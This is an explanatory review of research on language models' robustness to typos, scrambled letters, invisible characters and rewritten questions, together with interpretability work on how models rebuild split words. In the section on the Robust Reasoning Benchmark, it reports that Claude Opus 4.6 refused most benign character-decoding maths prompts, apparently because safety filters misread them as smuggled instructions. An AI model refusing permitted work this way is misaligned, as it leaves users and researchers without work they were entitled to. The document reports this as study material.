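| −6 dB | 34.7% | 70.2% | 35.5 | 2.8 |
| −3 dB, one group | 51.9% | 86.3% | 34.4 | 2.7 |
| −3 dB, another group | 45.1% | 82.4% | 37.3 | 2.9 |
| 0 dB | 68.6% | 93.9% | 25.3 | 2.4 |

As the noise gets weaker, the gap nearly doubles and then shrinks again, while $k$ stays between 2.4 and 2.9. Calculated separately for each person, $k$ averaged 2.72. Grammar alone gave a $k$ of 1.38 and meaning multiplied that by 1.97, so meaning helped these listeners more than grammar did.

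Near the ends of the scale, small errors in a score change $k$ a lot, and Boothroyd and Nittrouer left out any score below 5 or above 95 percent. Their rule would exclude Reader B's 99 percent. If B had scored 98, $k$ would have been 1.7 instead of 2.

The other limit, which matters more for text, is that the derivation assumes noise weakens the context along with the word. In many tests on language models the neighbouring words stay clean, so context alone fails at a fixed rate, say 30 percent, however badly the program damages the target. Then $k$ is no longer constant, and it is 2.7 when the reader misses half the words without context but 1.5 when the reader misses a tenth of them. For these tests it is simpler to divide the error rate with context by the error rate without it.

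### Trying the formula on machines

In *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024) used $k$ to compare speech recognisers. They couldn't easily give the systems random words, so they sorted recordings of real speech into three groups by how well a language model predicted the text. They added noise to the recordings at many levels and fitted $k$ to the error rates.

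On recordings like those the systems had trained on, $k$ for the most predictable group ranged from about 1.3 to 1.6. An older recogniser with a simple language model had a $k$ of 1.34 on the clearer recordings. Wav2Vec 2.0, a large neural network, had a $k$ of 1.57 without a separate language model, so it had evidently learned to predict text while learning to recognise speech. These values cannot be compared with the 2.7 for people, because even the least predictable group consisted of real sentences.

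Robertson and colleagues also used $k$ to find out why speech recognisers do badly on African American English. Without added noise, the large Wav2Vec model got 2.2 percent of words wrong on the clearer recordings and 46.2 percent on recordings of speakers from Princeville, North Carolina. If unfamiliar wording had been the cause, context should have helped less and $k$ should have moved toward 1. But $k$ was 1.70, no lower than on the familiar recordings, and Robertson and colleagues conclude that the systems mostly fail to recognise the sounds. They add that $k$ has sometimes varied with noise level in studies of human listeners.

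Applying $k$ to a model that reads text is an illustration rather than an established method, but it can show whether a change in the gap is more than a change in plain reading skill. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of their document reader. One learned only to produce the text in an image, and the other also had to redraw the image, so that it would keep track of fine strokes. At the lowest image resolution they got these results:

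| Training | Normal text | Shuffled text | Gap (points) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 84.7% | 55.4% | 29.3 | 2.3 |
| Text and redrawing | 87.4% | 72.1% | 15.3 | 1.6 |

The second version's gap could have shrunk only because that version reads shuffled text much better. But $k$ fell too, so the version trained on redrawing seems both to need context less and to benefit less from it. Liu and colleagues treat the gap with caution because shuffled characters are unlike a model's usual input and split into odd tokens, so part of the gap may be unrelated to meaning.

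### Other reasons for a low score

That caution applies to every score described so far. A model can do worse on damaged text for several reasons unrelated to its use of context, and some of these reasons can also make it look better than it is.

Noise may destroy information that the answer depends on, so researchers check that the right answer survives. Romanou and colleagues gave three experts pairs of original and damaged questions and asked whether the same answer still held. They then had GPT-5 judge 2,400 more pairs in the same way, and it found that the answer survived in all but five (99.8 percent). In those five, the noise had damaged words that the question's logic depended on, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting a small word such as "of" from a statement about quantities. The check is a little lenient, because the judges could see the original question, which makes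 the damaged one easier to understand.

A second possibility is that the form of the input, such as rare tokens, makes the model perform worse even if it could work out every word. One way to test this is to insert invisible characters, as Zhuo and colleagues did, because they change the tokens but not the letters. Another is to split a clean word into unusual tokens.

*Brittlebench* includes a simpler test, which adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the question and leaves its words unchanged. Ten quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's average from 43.48 to 21.87, more than twice the 9.32 points it lost to typos. A drop under noise is therefore poor evidence that this model has trouble reading the corrupted text, because its score can fall just as far when the words are intact. GPT-5 lost 0.77 points to the quotation marks and 9.32 to the typos, so a general sensitivity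 to odd formatting can't explain its trouble with typos.

Memorised test items can distort the result in either direction. A model that met a question in training may recognise it from a few surviving words and give the stored answer, which makes it look robust. Or the damage may stop it from recognising the question and recalling the answer, which makes the drop look too large. Cao and colleagues guarded against this with 346 news questions dated 17 March to 4 August 2023, later than the 14 March version of GPT-4 they tested. The random-letter floor adds some protection, because it includes answers the model can give from memory without a readable passage, and the relative gain subtracts them. Current models may have seen these news questions in training, so repeating the test on one requires newer questions.

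Refusals also complicate scoring. Given a badly garbled question, a model may ask what the user meant or decline to answer, and a scoring program that counts this as an error treats caution as misreading. If a model answers 70 of 100 garbled questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 20, its accuracy is 70 percent overall and 87.5 percent on the questions it attempted. A fair report would give both figures and the number declined. Researchers can also rule out refusals by not asking for a written answer. For the open models, Romanou and colleagues took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability.

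Cao and colleagues note that a model may also fail to restore a scrambled sentence because the request is unusual and it can't follow the instruction. So they also ask ordinary questions about scrambled passages, which is a more familiar task. Trouble with the instruction does seem to explain part of the failure. With every word fully scrambled, the open model Falcon-180B had a recovery rate below zero when given only the instruction and above zero when also given three worked examples.

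Models that write code can fail in a similar way. When Romanou and colleagues inserted spaces into the words of programming problems, models copied the spaces into their programs and wrote lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The logic was right, but the program wouldn't run, and the score fell almost to zero.

### Telling brittleness from luck

Part of any drop may be due to chance, and the simplest source of chance is the size of the test. A model that gets 80 percent of 346 questions right has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a 3-point difference between two models on such a test means little. Comparing the same questions in clean and damaged form narrows the margin, because hard questions are then hard in both versions.

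A model may get some answers right and others wrong because some questions are harder for it, or because its answers depend on how a question is written. In March 2026, Romanou and colleagues published a variance decomposition that separates these two effects.

They first make many versions of every question. One is the original, and the others each carry one of fifteen kinds of change that should not affect the answer. Some damage words, for example with typos, missing filler words or extra spaces. Others pad the question, add a sentence that gives the model a persona, or paraphrase the text. Each model answers every version, and the results go into a grid with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. A small invented grid shows how the calculation works:

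| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Padding | Share right | Variance in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Nine of the sixteen answers are right, a mean of 0.5625, and the variance of the whole grid is 0.246. The next step splits this number in two:

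$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{brittleness}}$$

$Y$ is whether the answer is right, $D$ is the question, and $P$ is the version of the question. The difficulty part is the variance of the "share right" column, 0.137, and is large when a model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The brittleness part is the average of the last column, 0.109, and is large when the model's answer to the same question changes from one version to another. The two parts add up to 0.246, and the brittleness score is the brittleness part divided by this total, here 44 percent.

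This score differs from a drop in accuracy. If a model gets one question right only when it is clean and another right only when it has typos, average accuracy doesn't change, but both questions add to the brittleness part. The score therefore detects instability that average accuracy misses, but doesn't show whether the changes made the model worse.

The brittleness part accounted for about half of the total variance in most of the open models. The two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had lower total variance, but the brittleness part still made up about a quarter of it or more. Large models showed the same pattern as small ones. The brittleness part exceeded half on two of the six tests, the general-knowledge exam MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of that material, so they differ mainly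 in how sensitive they are to wording. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases.

The drops vary widely. The March 2026 version of the study put the largest at about 12 percent, and a later revision put it at about 21 percent. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2 percent on MMLU and by 4.3 points on average across the six tests. Letting the model write out its reasoning helped only a little, cutting its average loss on the most harmful word-level changes from 2.79 points to 2.38. Paraphrases did little harm to most models and sometimes helped.

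The calculation has one gap, which Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same question in the same version can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. The full formula has a third part for this:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{difficulty} + \text{brittleness} + \text{variation between runs}$$

Measuring the third part takes several runs of every version, and the study made only one, so its method counts any chance variation as brittleness. For example, a model that ignored the wording and answered every question by tossing a coin would produce rows of mixed ones and zeros, and the method would report it as highly brittle. This hardly matters for the open models, because comparing fixed probabilities gives the same result every time. For the commercial models, which Romanou and colleagues could only query over the internet, the reported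 share is an upper limit on the effect of wording. They kept randomness low by setting it to zero for Claude and running GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but they did not measure how much was left.

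## How language models perform on misspelled and scrambled text

In 2023, GPT-4 could already read text that most people can't. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao and colleagues scrambled the words of news sentences and asked several models to restore the originals. Given "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna", GPT-4 answered "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament". The table shows the share of the damage that three OpenAI models repaired.

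| Model | First and last letters in place | All letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 | 89% | 37% |

The three models performed fairly similarly on the milder scramble, which many people can also read. Full scrambling barely affected GPT-4, but the two older models did much worse. The open models of the time did worse still, and without worked examples, none of them brought fully scrambled sentences closer to the originals on average.

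GPT-4 could also answer questions about scrambled passages. When the researchers scrambled every word of a news passage, GPT-4's relative gain was 87.8 percent, meaning it kept that share of the benefit of a readable passage. On mathematics questions with five options, scrambling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9 to 64.2 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 52.8 to 29.9 percent, not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing.

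Cao and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-4, so they could only suggest reasons for its skill with scrambled text. It may have trained on a lot of text with errors, or the skill may appear as models get bigger. They tested the first idea on Llama 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, most of which had 30 percent of their longer words scrambled. Afterwards it restored fully scrambled text better than Falcon-180B, a model nearly fourteen times its size. Training on scrambled text can therefore make up for a large difference in size, though this doesn't show that GPT-4 learned the skill that way.

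### School mathematics under three kinds of noise

Newer open models can do much of what only GPT-4 could do in 2023. Zhuo and colleagues tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Every answer is a whole number, so a model that can't read the problem will almost never guess right, and the scores need no correction for luck. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Reasoning" means the model writes out a long train of thought before it answers.

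| Model | Clean | 30% of words shuffled | 100% shuffled | 30% with typos | 100% with typos | One invisible character | Three invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 94.4 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.3 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.4 | 91.8 | 58.0 | 68.4 | 6.6 | 79.8 | 36.6 |
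| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 85.7 | 71.6 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6 | 81.5 | 38.4 | 61.6 | 2.7 | 57.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 71.6 | 40.7 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 79.8 | 35.8 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

The percentages refer to words of three or more letters. A word "with typos" has four typos, and the invisible characters follow every visible character.

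DeepSeek with reasoning lost only 4 points when the program shuffled the letters in every word of three letters or more. Every model lost far more than that on typos. The models also rank differently from one kind of noise to another, so a model's score on one kind is a poor guide to its score on another. With typos, Llama 3.1 70B solved 62.5 percent and Qwen3-235B without reasoning solved 50.3 percent. With an invisible character after each letter, Llama solved 10.0 percent and Qwen3-235B solved 66.3 percent.

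Typos in 30 percent of the words harmed Qwen3-30B nearly as much as shuffling the letters of every word. It scored 48.2 percent with the typos and 40.7 percent with the shuffling. People would find the shuffled text far harder to read, but shuffling keeps all of a word's letters, while typos can remove some. When Zhuo and colleagues tested four kinds of typo separately, deletions did the most harm and insertions the least, as we would expect if losing letters is the problem. No single kind did nearly as much harm as all four together.

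*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, supports this explanation. It compared typing errors that replace letters with errors that swap or double them, which leave every original letter on the page. With 15.7 percent of the characters changed, replacing letters lowered performance by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. People also find replaced letters harder to read than swapped ones, as the experiments on jumbled words showed. But a full shuffle, which moves letters far from their places, seems to impair reading much more in people than in models.

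Some of the damage from typos may be impossible for any reader to undo. The program that adds them doesn't change digits, but it can alter number words. It may drop the "w" from "two", replace the "t" with a 7, swap the remaining characters and add a stray letter, which gives something like "o7k". Nobody could recover the number from that. Shuffling the letters of "two" instead gives "wot" or "owt", which a reader can usually work out. It isn't known how many of the GSM8K problems became unanswerable, but the scores of 1 to 16 percent with typos in every word probably reflect the noise as much as the models' abilities.

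### Irrelevant text that helped

Zhuo and colleagues also put a short story in front of each problem. A girl called Little Fusu plays the arcade game maimai DX every day, and the staff will turn on the machine only if she answers a problem. The story has nothing in it that helps with the mathematics. The researchers wrote three versions, the longest padded out with facts about the game, such as its likeness to a washing machine. They then applied the noise and gave the result to Qwen3-30B without reasoning:

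| Noise | No story | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of words with typos | 48.2 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| 70% with typos | 12.2 | 22.9 | 21.1 | 22.4 |
| 30% shuffled | 71.6 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| 70% shuffled | 51.3 | 56.9 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
| 100% shuffled | 40.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| One invisible character | 43.4 | 37.0 | 28.9 | 5.2 |

On clean problems, the short and long stories made almost no difference (93.6 and 93.2 percent, compared with 94.1 percent without a story). The printed figure for the medium story is 3.5 percent, which must be a misprint.

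The story raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 points under typos and most levels of shuffling. Context may do more than make damaged words predictable, since a story about an arcade doesn't make "bolts of fiber" any likelier. The short version, about fifty words long, gave nearly the whole gain, so the model can't have needed much extra text to learn the pattern of the noise. In all three versions, the model reads that a problem is coming and that it should help solve it. This may matter when the problem itself is hard to recognise, but that is a guess. An experiment with a story that never mentions a problem could test it.

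With invisible characters, accuracy instead fell steadily as the story grew, from 43.4 percent to 5.2 percent. Each letter of the story adds another meaningless token.

The fully shuffled row is the hardest to explain. The story helped when 70 percent of the words were shuffled but badly hurt performance at 100 percent. Perhaps the model needs a few intact words to tell where the story stops and the problem starts. The drop is so abrupt that it could also come from a mistake in the experiment, so the result should be repeated before anyone relies on it much.

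### Ordinary typing errors

People rarely make four typing errors in one word. To measure how much accuracy models lose on everyday input, Hu and colleagues imitated typing slips and the text that dictation software produces. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions, covering arithmetic, programming and multiple choice, and scored about 550,000 answers. The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to the clean questions.

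| Change to the question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Missing space between two words | −0.9% |
| Letter doubled | −1.4% |
| Neighbouring key hit as well | −2.1% |
| Two letters swapped | −2.8% |
| Neighbouring key hit instead | −5.0% |
| Letter replaced at random | −5.9% |
| "Um" and "like" added to the written question | −4.4% |
| Reworded as a prepared talk | −4.1% |
| Reworded as casual speech | −7.4% |
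| Casual speech, with "um" and "like" removed again | −7.6% |
| Casual speech, compressed into textbook style | −24.1% |

The four least harmful types of error all leave the original letters in place. The researchers also varied the number of typing errors. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12 percent of the words had an error, then fell, and with an error in every word, GSM8K scores dropped by 30 to 40 points. Three errors in each of 20 percent of the words did about twice the harm of one error in each of 50 percent. A word with three wrong letters is often unreadable, while a word with one is usually still readable, especially when the words around it are correct.

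The spoken versions lowered accuracy more than the typing errors did, although their words were spelled correctly. A language model wrote them, so they ramble like speech but have none of the mishearings that a real recording would add. Hu and colleagues went through 20 arithmetic problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in writing and failed in casual speech. They found no calculation errors, but in 11 cases the model had attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it. In one problem, two DVDs had been played 356 and 135 times, and each could be played 1,000 times before it broke. In the run-on spoken version, the model applied the 1,000-play limit to the pair and answered that 509 plays were left instead of 1,509.

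Compression did the most harm by far, partly because it changed the meaning of some questions. The language model that wrote the compressed questions also judged them, and it rated only 73 percent as having kept their original meaning. On those, the loss was 14.9 percent, still the largest in the study. This is a concern for dictation software that tidies up what a person said before sending it on.

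Hu and colleagues trace most of the harm to the loss of tokens from the clean question. Across 18 kinds of change, the share of original tokens that survived predicted the effect on accuracy well (a correlation of 0.79), while the share of new tokens predicted it only weakly (−0.28). This fits the results for compressed questions, which kept only 52 percent of the original tokens. It fits less well with the results for swapped and replaced letters, since both changes break a word's token but one does ten times as much harm as the other. The harm seems to depend both on how many tokens survive and on whether the letters do.

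When the study's researchers gave the models the same clean questions twice with randomness switched off, 7.5 percent of the answers still changed between right and wrong because of small variations in how the hardware does arithmetic. These changes mostly cancel out in an average, but they mean that a single answer changing after a typo is weak evidence that the typo caused the change.

Patients who are ill or frightened are more likely than most people to type badly. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, by Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, cites figures that about 14 percent of health searches contain typos. The researchers tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older model trained on medical text. The models had to judge the mood of short messages, sort medical abstracts by condition and answer questions about hospital notes.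 The researchers added typos, replaced words with others that sound alike, or removed words.

In 56 percent of 270 results, models scored higher on corrupted text than on clean text, or less than 5 percent lower. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as robustness. Scores fell further in the other 44 percent, and in 15 results (5.6 percent of the total) they fell by more than half. Nine of those 15 came from the GPT model judging the mood of messages, which are short and provide little context.

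Removing words did more harm than typos or sound-alikes. In one example, the program deleted "icterus" and "life" from a question about a patient's "scleral icterus" (a yellowing of the eyes) and "quality of life". Any reader can restore "life", but restoring "icterus" takes medical knowledge, and a wrong guess would produce a confident answer about some other symptom. A typo such as "diabtes" is much less likely to cause that mistake.

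### When typos seem to raise a score

Noise sometimes appears to improve a model's performance. Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, after adding typos to it. At a typo rate of 16 percent, far above the roughly 3 percent they give as normal for people, accuracy was 9 percent lower for the large model, Opus, and 22 percent higher for the small one, Haiku.

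The researchers first suspected that hard-to-read text made Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 try harder, as some research suggests awkward fonts do for students. If so, the models' answers should have become longer, but both models gave shorter ones. Typos improved the performance of both Haiku models but not of the other small models tested, which came from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. On two other tests, BIG-Bench Hard and the science test GPQA, typos lowered Haiku's scores, as they normally do.

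Haiku's score improved with typos because of how the scoring program worked. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code per answer, and the program ran only the last, which wasn't always the solution. As the typos increased, Haiku switched to writing a single block about 20 percent of the time, so the program ran the solution more often. Once the researchers scored every block, the improvement disappeared. Changing the scoring alone raised Haiku's score from 31 to 53 percent, a bigger effect than most studies find for noise.

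In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested twelve open models on multiple-choice questions in which 10, 30 or 50 percent of the words had typos, doubled letters or missing letters. Google's Gemma 2 2B scored above its clean result on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and a few small models gained slightly on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Gains this small may be due to chance. Average MMLU scores varied by 0.5 to 1 point when Kodavali and Singh generated the noise with different seeds, and that range doesn't include any variation between runs of the same questions.

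### The strongest models on text they have to decode

Typos barely affect the best commercial models, so researchers have turned to harsher tests. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, and rewrote each one in 13 ways that a person could undo with pen and paper. Some of the rewrites spell each word backwards or reverse the order of the words. Others interleave two problems letter by letter, or write the text into a grid so that it runs down one column and up the next.

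The test transforms text by rules rather than adding random noise. The prompt gives the rule in plain English for nearly every transformation and instructs the model to decode the problem before solving it. The model therefore only has to follow a procedure accurately over a few hundred characters, which is a different skill from reading typos, where it has to work out what happened to each word. Guessing from context won't help much because the problems are full of numbers and symbols.

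Averaged over the 13 transformations, accuracy fell by 3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026. The five open models lost much more, with a drop of 47 percent for Qwen3-30B with reasoning and up to 54 percent for the worst. All the models did fairly well when the prompt changed the meaning of words, for example by defining "most" to mean "least". The open models did very badly on transformations that split words into single characters. Qwen3-30B solved no problems when letters from two problems alternated.

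On the 2024 problems, even Gemini's score fell from 99 percent when the text snaked along the rows of a grid to 65 percent when it snaked down the columns. Qwen3-30B fell from 16 percent to about 1. A model receives a grid as one long line, row after row, so neighbouring letters in a column are far apart in its input.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, which would place it with the open models, but it did so because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the strange text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions, though they didn't test this. The refusals left those problems unanswered, but they don't show whether Claude could have decoded the text. On ordinary typos, the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than half as much accuracy as GPT-5 in *Brittlebench*.

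### Where models fail, and how far reasoning helps

Large models generally resist noise better than small ones, but the trend is clear only under heavy noise and over a wide range of sizes. When Zhuo and colleagues shuffled 30 percent of words, Qwen3 models scored 26.5 percent at 0.6 billion parameters, 67.0 at 8 billion and 85.7 at 235 billion. Scores followed size less closely with typos. With typos in 30 percent of the words, Qwen3-32B scored 62.0 percent and the 235-billion model scored 50.3, possibly because the larger model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for any one token.

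Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between a model's size and how much its score dropped. Their models had 1 to 14 billion parameters and came from different companies, so differences in training could easily hide an effect of size. The largest drops were 10.6 percent for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on MMLU and 9.8 percent for the much bigger Phi-4 on MuSR. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the Phi models suffered because Microsoft trained them largely on synthetic and carefully filtered text, which contains few misspellings. This explanation fits with the Llama 2 experiment, where training on damaged text made a small model better than a big one.

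The size of the loss depends as much on the task as on the model. Hu and colleagues found an average loss, across all their changes, of 1.1 points on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, 4.3 on the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K and 5.3 on programming. Spoken input lowered scores by 6 to 7 points more than typed input did on arithmetic and programming, but by no more than typed input on multiple choice. A model can recognise the right answer among several options even when it has only partly understood the question. In a word problem it has no options to choose from, and misreading one quantity makes the answer wrong.

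Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models across languages with MulTypo, their generator of realistic typing errors. Typos did the most harm on tasks that need reasoning or a written answer, and less on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also did less harm in languages with plenty of training text. Training a model to follow instructions raised its scores on clean text but could make it more sensitive to typos.

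Memorised questions don't seem to explain the losses. Hu and colleagues tested models on new problems in the style of GSM8K, written so that the models couldn't have seen them, and found that spoken wording did 79 percent as much harm as it had on the original. They leave open whether memorisation accounts for the difference.

Reasoning helps models a great deal with lightly damaged text. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems with reasoning off and then on. Replacing letters at random lowered its score by 7.3 points without reasoning and by no measurable amount with it. Typos from hitting a neighbouring key lowered the score by 6.8 points without reasoning and 1.8 with it. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's score from 48.2 to 61.6 percent when 30 percent of the words had typos, and from 43.4 to 57.5 percent when an invisible character followed each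 visible one.

Reasoning did little for the spoken questions. The loss on casual speech fell from 6.4 points to 5.5, and the loss on compressed questions rose from 27.0 to 33.5. Hu and colleagues argue that reasoning can repair a question only if its tokens are still there. But a random wrong letter also destroys a token, and reasoning repaired that damage completely. A simpler explanation is that a misspelled word still carries enough information to identify it, while a compressed question may have lost a fact that reasoning can't recover. The evidence comes from one model and 164 problems, which is too little to settle which explanation is right.

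Reasoning can also hurt performance. With every word of three letters or more shuffled, it lowered Qwen3-235B's score from 71.6 to 58.0 percent, although at 70 percent shuffling it had raised the score from 76.0 to 88.2. DeepSeek gained from reasoning even on fully shuffled text, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop. Results for open models in the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* may help explain it. Nvidia's Nemotron-7B solved none of the problems laid out around the edge of a rectangle. Instead of giving up, it kept reasoning without progress for an average of 27,000 tokens, close to the limit of 32,000.

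Long attempts to unscramble a question may hurt a model's answer even when they succeed. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several clean, unrelated problems in one go and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone. While working on it, the models the researchers could inspect still gave 10 to 16.5 percent of their attention to the earlier problems. Pages of unscrambling may interfere in the same way when a model starts on the mathematics.

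## How a model reconstructs a damaged word internally

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. It consists of many heads, each of which computes, for every token, how much weight to give that token and each earlier one. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the token's vector. The vector at a given layer is called the token's hidden state.

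The models in this section process text from left to right, so the hidden state at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a tokenizer cuts "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", the state at "doct" cannot depend on "ro". The state at the last piece is the first that can depend on all the letters, so researchers look there for signs of "doctor".

They usually compare two hidden states by their cosine similarity:

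$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 divided by 25, or 0.96. If the state at "ro" is very similar to the state the same model computes for an intact "doctor", the model has probably recovered the word.

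Similarity alone can't show which part of the model reconstructed the word. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model. One way is ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. Another is activation patching, in which they run the model on two inputs, copy a component's output from one run into the other, and see how the result changes.

### Joining the pieces

Unusual tokens alone do little to lower a large model's accuracy. Zhuo and colleagues gave models clean GSM8K problems but made every character a separate token. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

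| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 |

When the researchers instead cut each word at a random point and tokenized the halves separately, Qwen3-30B lost 0.6 points and Llama 3.1 70B lost 0.4. In their answers to the character-by-character problems, the models didn't mention the odd tokens or spell the words out again, so they must join the pieces inside their layers.

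Older models were worse at reconstructing damaged words. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, found that the models they tested couldn't compute a word's meaning accurately when noise caused it to be split into completely different pieces, very small pieces or many extra pieces.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took Llama 2 7B's hidden state at a word's last piece and checked which word in the model's vocabulary it was closest to. When they split correctly spelled words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", the closest word was the original more than 80 percent of the time at the best layer, around the middle of the model. When they added a typo, the figure was about 40 percent. A third of the misspelled words did not match the original at any layer, compared with 7 percent of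 the correctly spelled ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward updates that pointed to the whole word, which occurred in about 5 percent of the layers. The share of words recovered fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random updates made almost no difference. Recovering a split word therefore depends largely on these feed-forward updates. The researchers didn't repeat this test on typos.

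In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole into two pieces. The model can recover the original word from some splits but not others. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicts almost the same next words as after an intact "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

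To find out why the model reconstructs some split words and not others, the researchers paired a successful split with a failed one that shared a piece. For example, the model reconstructs "poor" from "po" and "or" but fails to reconstruct "error" from "err" and "or". Both splits end in "or", so any difference must come from the earlier piece. The researchers then copied the output of the second layer's attention from the successful run into the failed one. On average, this closed 53 percent of the gap between the failed run and a full reconstruction of the successful word.

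In pairs that shared the first piece, such as "fo" in "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1 percent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53 percent. Attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines the information from both pieces.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labor in twelve models. Models that encode the distance between tokens, as most current ones do, need one to five layers, while models that learn a separate code for each absolute position need five to ten. A word cut into six pieces takes more layers than one cut into two, but Llama 2 has mostly assembled even the six-piece word after seven layers.

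This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from correctly spelled words. A misspelled word is harder because its pieces, even when joined perfectly, don't spell a word. The model must still get from "doctro" to "doctor", and the evidence for that step is weaker.

### Letters against context

*Word Form Matters* is the most direct attempt to find out whether a model reconstructs a damaged word from its letters or its context. Wei and colleagues tested three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, on passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions. Their grid combined five levels of scrambling, from none to all of the target word's inner letters, with five levels of context masking, from none to all of the surrounding words.

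For each condition and each layer $L$ they calculated a semantic reconstruction score:

$$\text{SemRecScore}^{(L)} = \frac{x_o^{(L)} \cdot x_s^{(L)}}{\lVert x_o^{(L)} \rVert \, \lVert x_s^{(L)} \rVert}$$

Here $x_o$ is the hidden state of the original word, which is always a single token, and $x_s$ is the hidden state of the last piece of the scrambled word. The score is their cosine similarity.

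At the lowest layer, scrambled words showed no similarity to the originals, however mild the scrambling. The similarity score then rose from layer to layer, ending close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled but only about 0.5 when all of them were. Context had little effect, even for fully scrambled words, where it could have helped most. The curves for the five context levels almost coincided, with a slight drop when no context was left. Wei and colleagues conclude that word form is the main factor and that, unlike people, the models don't rely more on context when the letters get harder to use.

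They tested the score against the models' behavior by comparing two scramble levels of the same word and checking whether the level with the lower score also changed the model's next-word predictions more. The share of cases where it did approached 100 percent as the levels moved further apart. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the widest comparison is between the intact word and the fully scrambled one, and an intact word by definition has a score of 1 and no change in predictions. The informative comparisons are between two scrambled versions.

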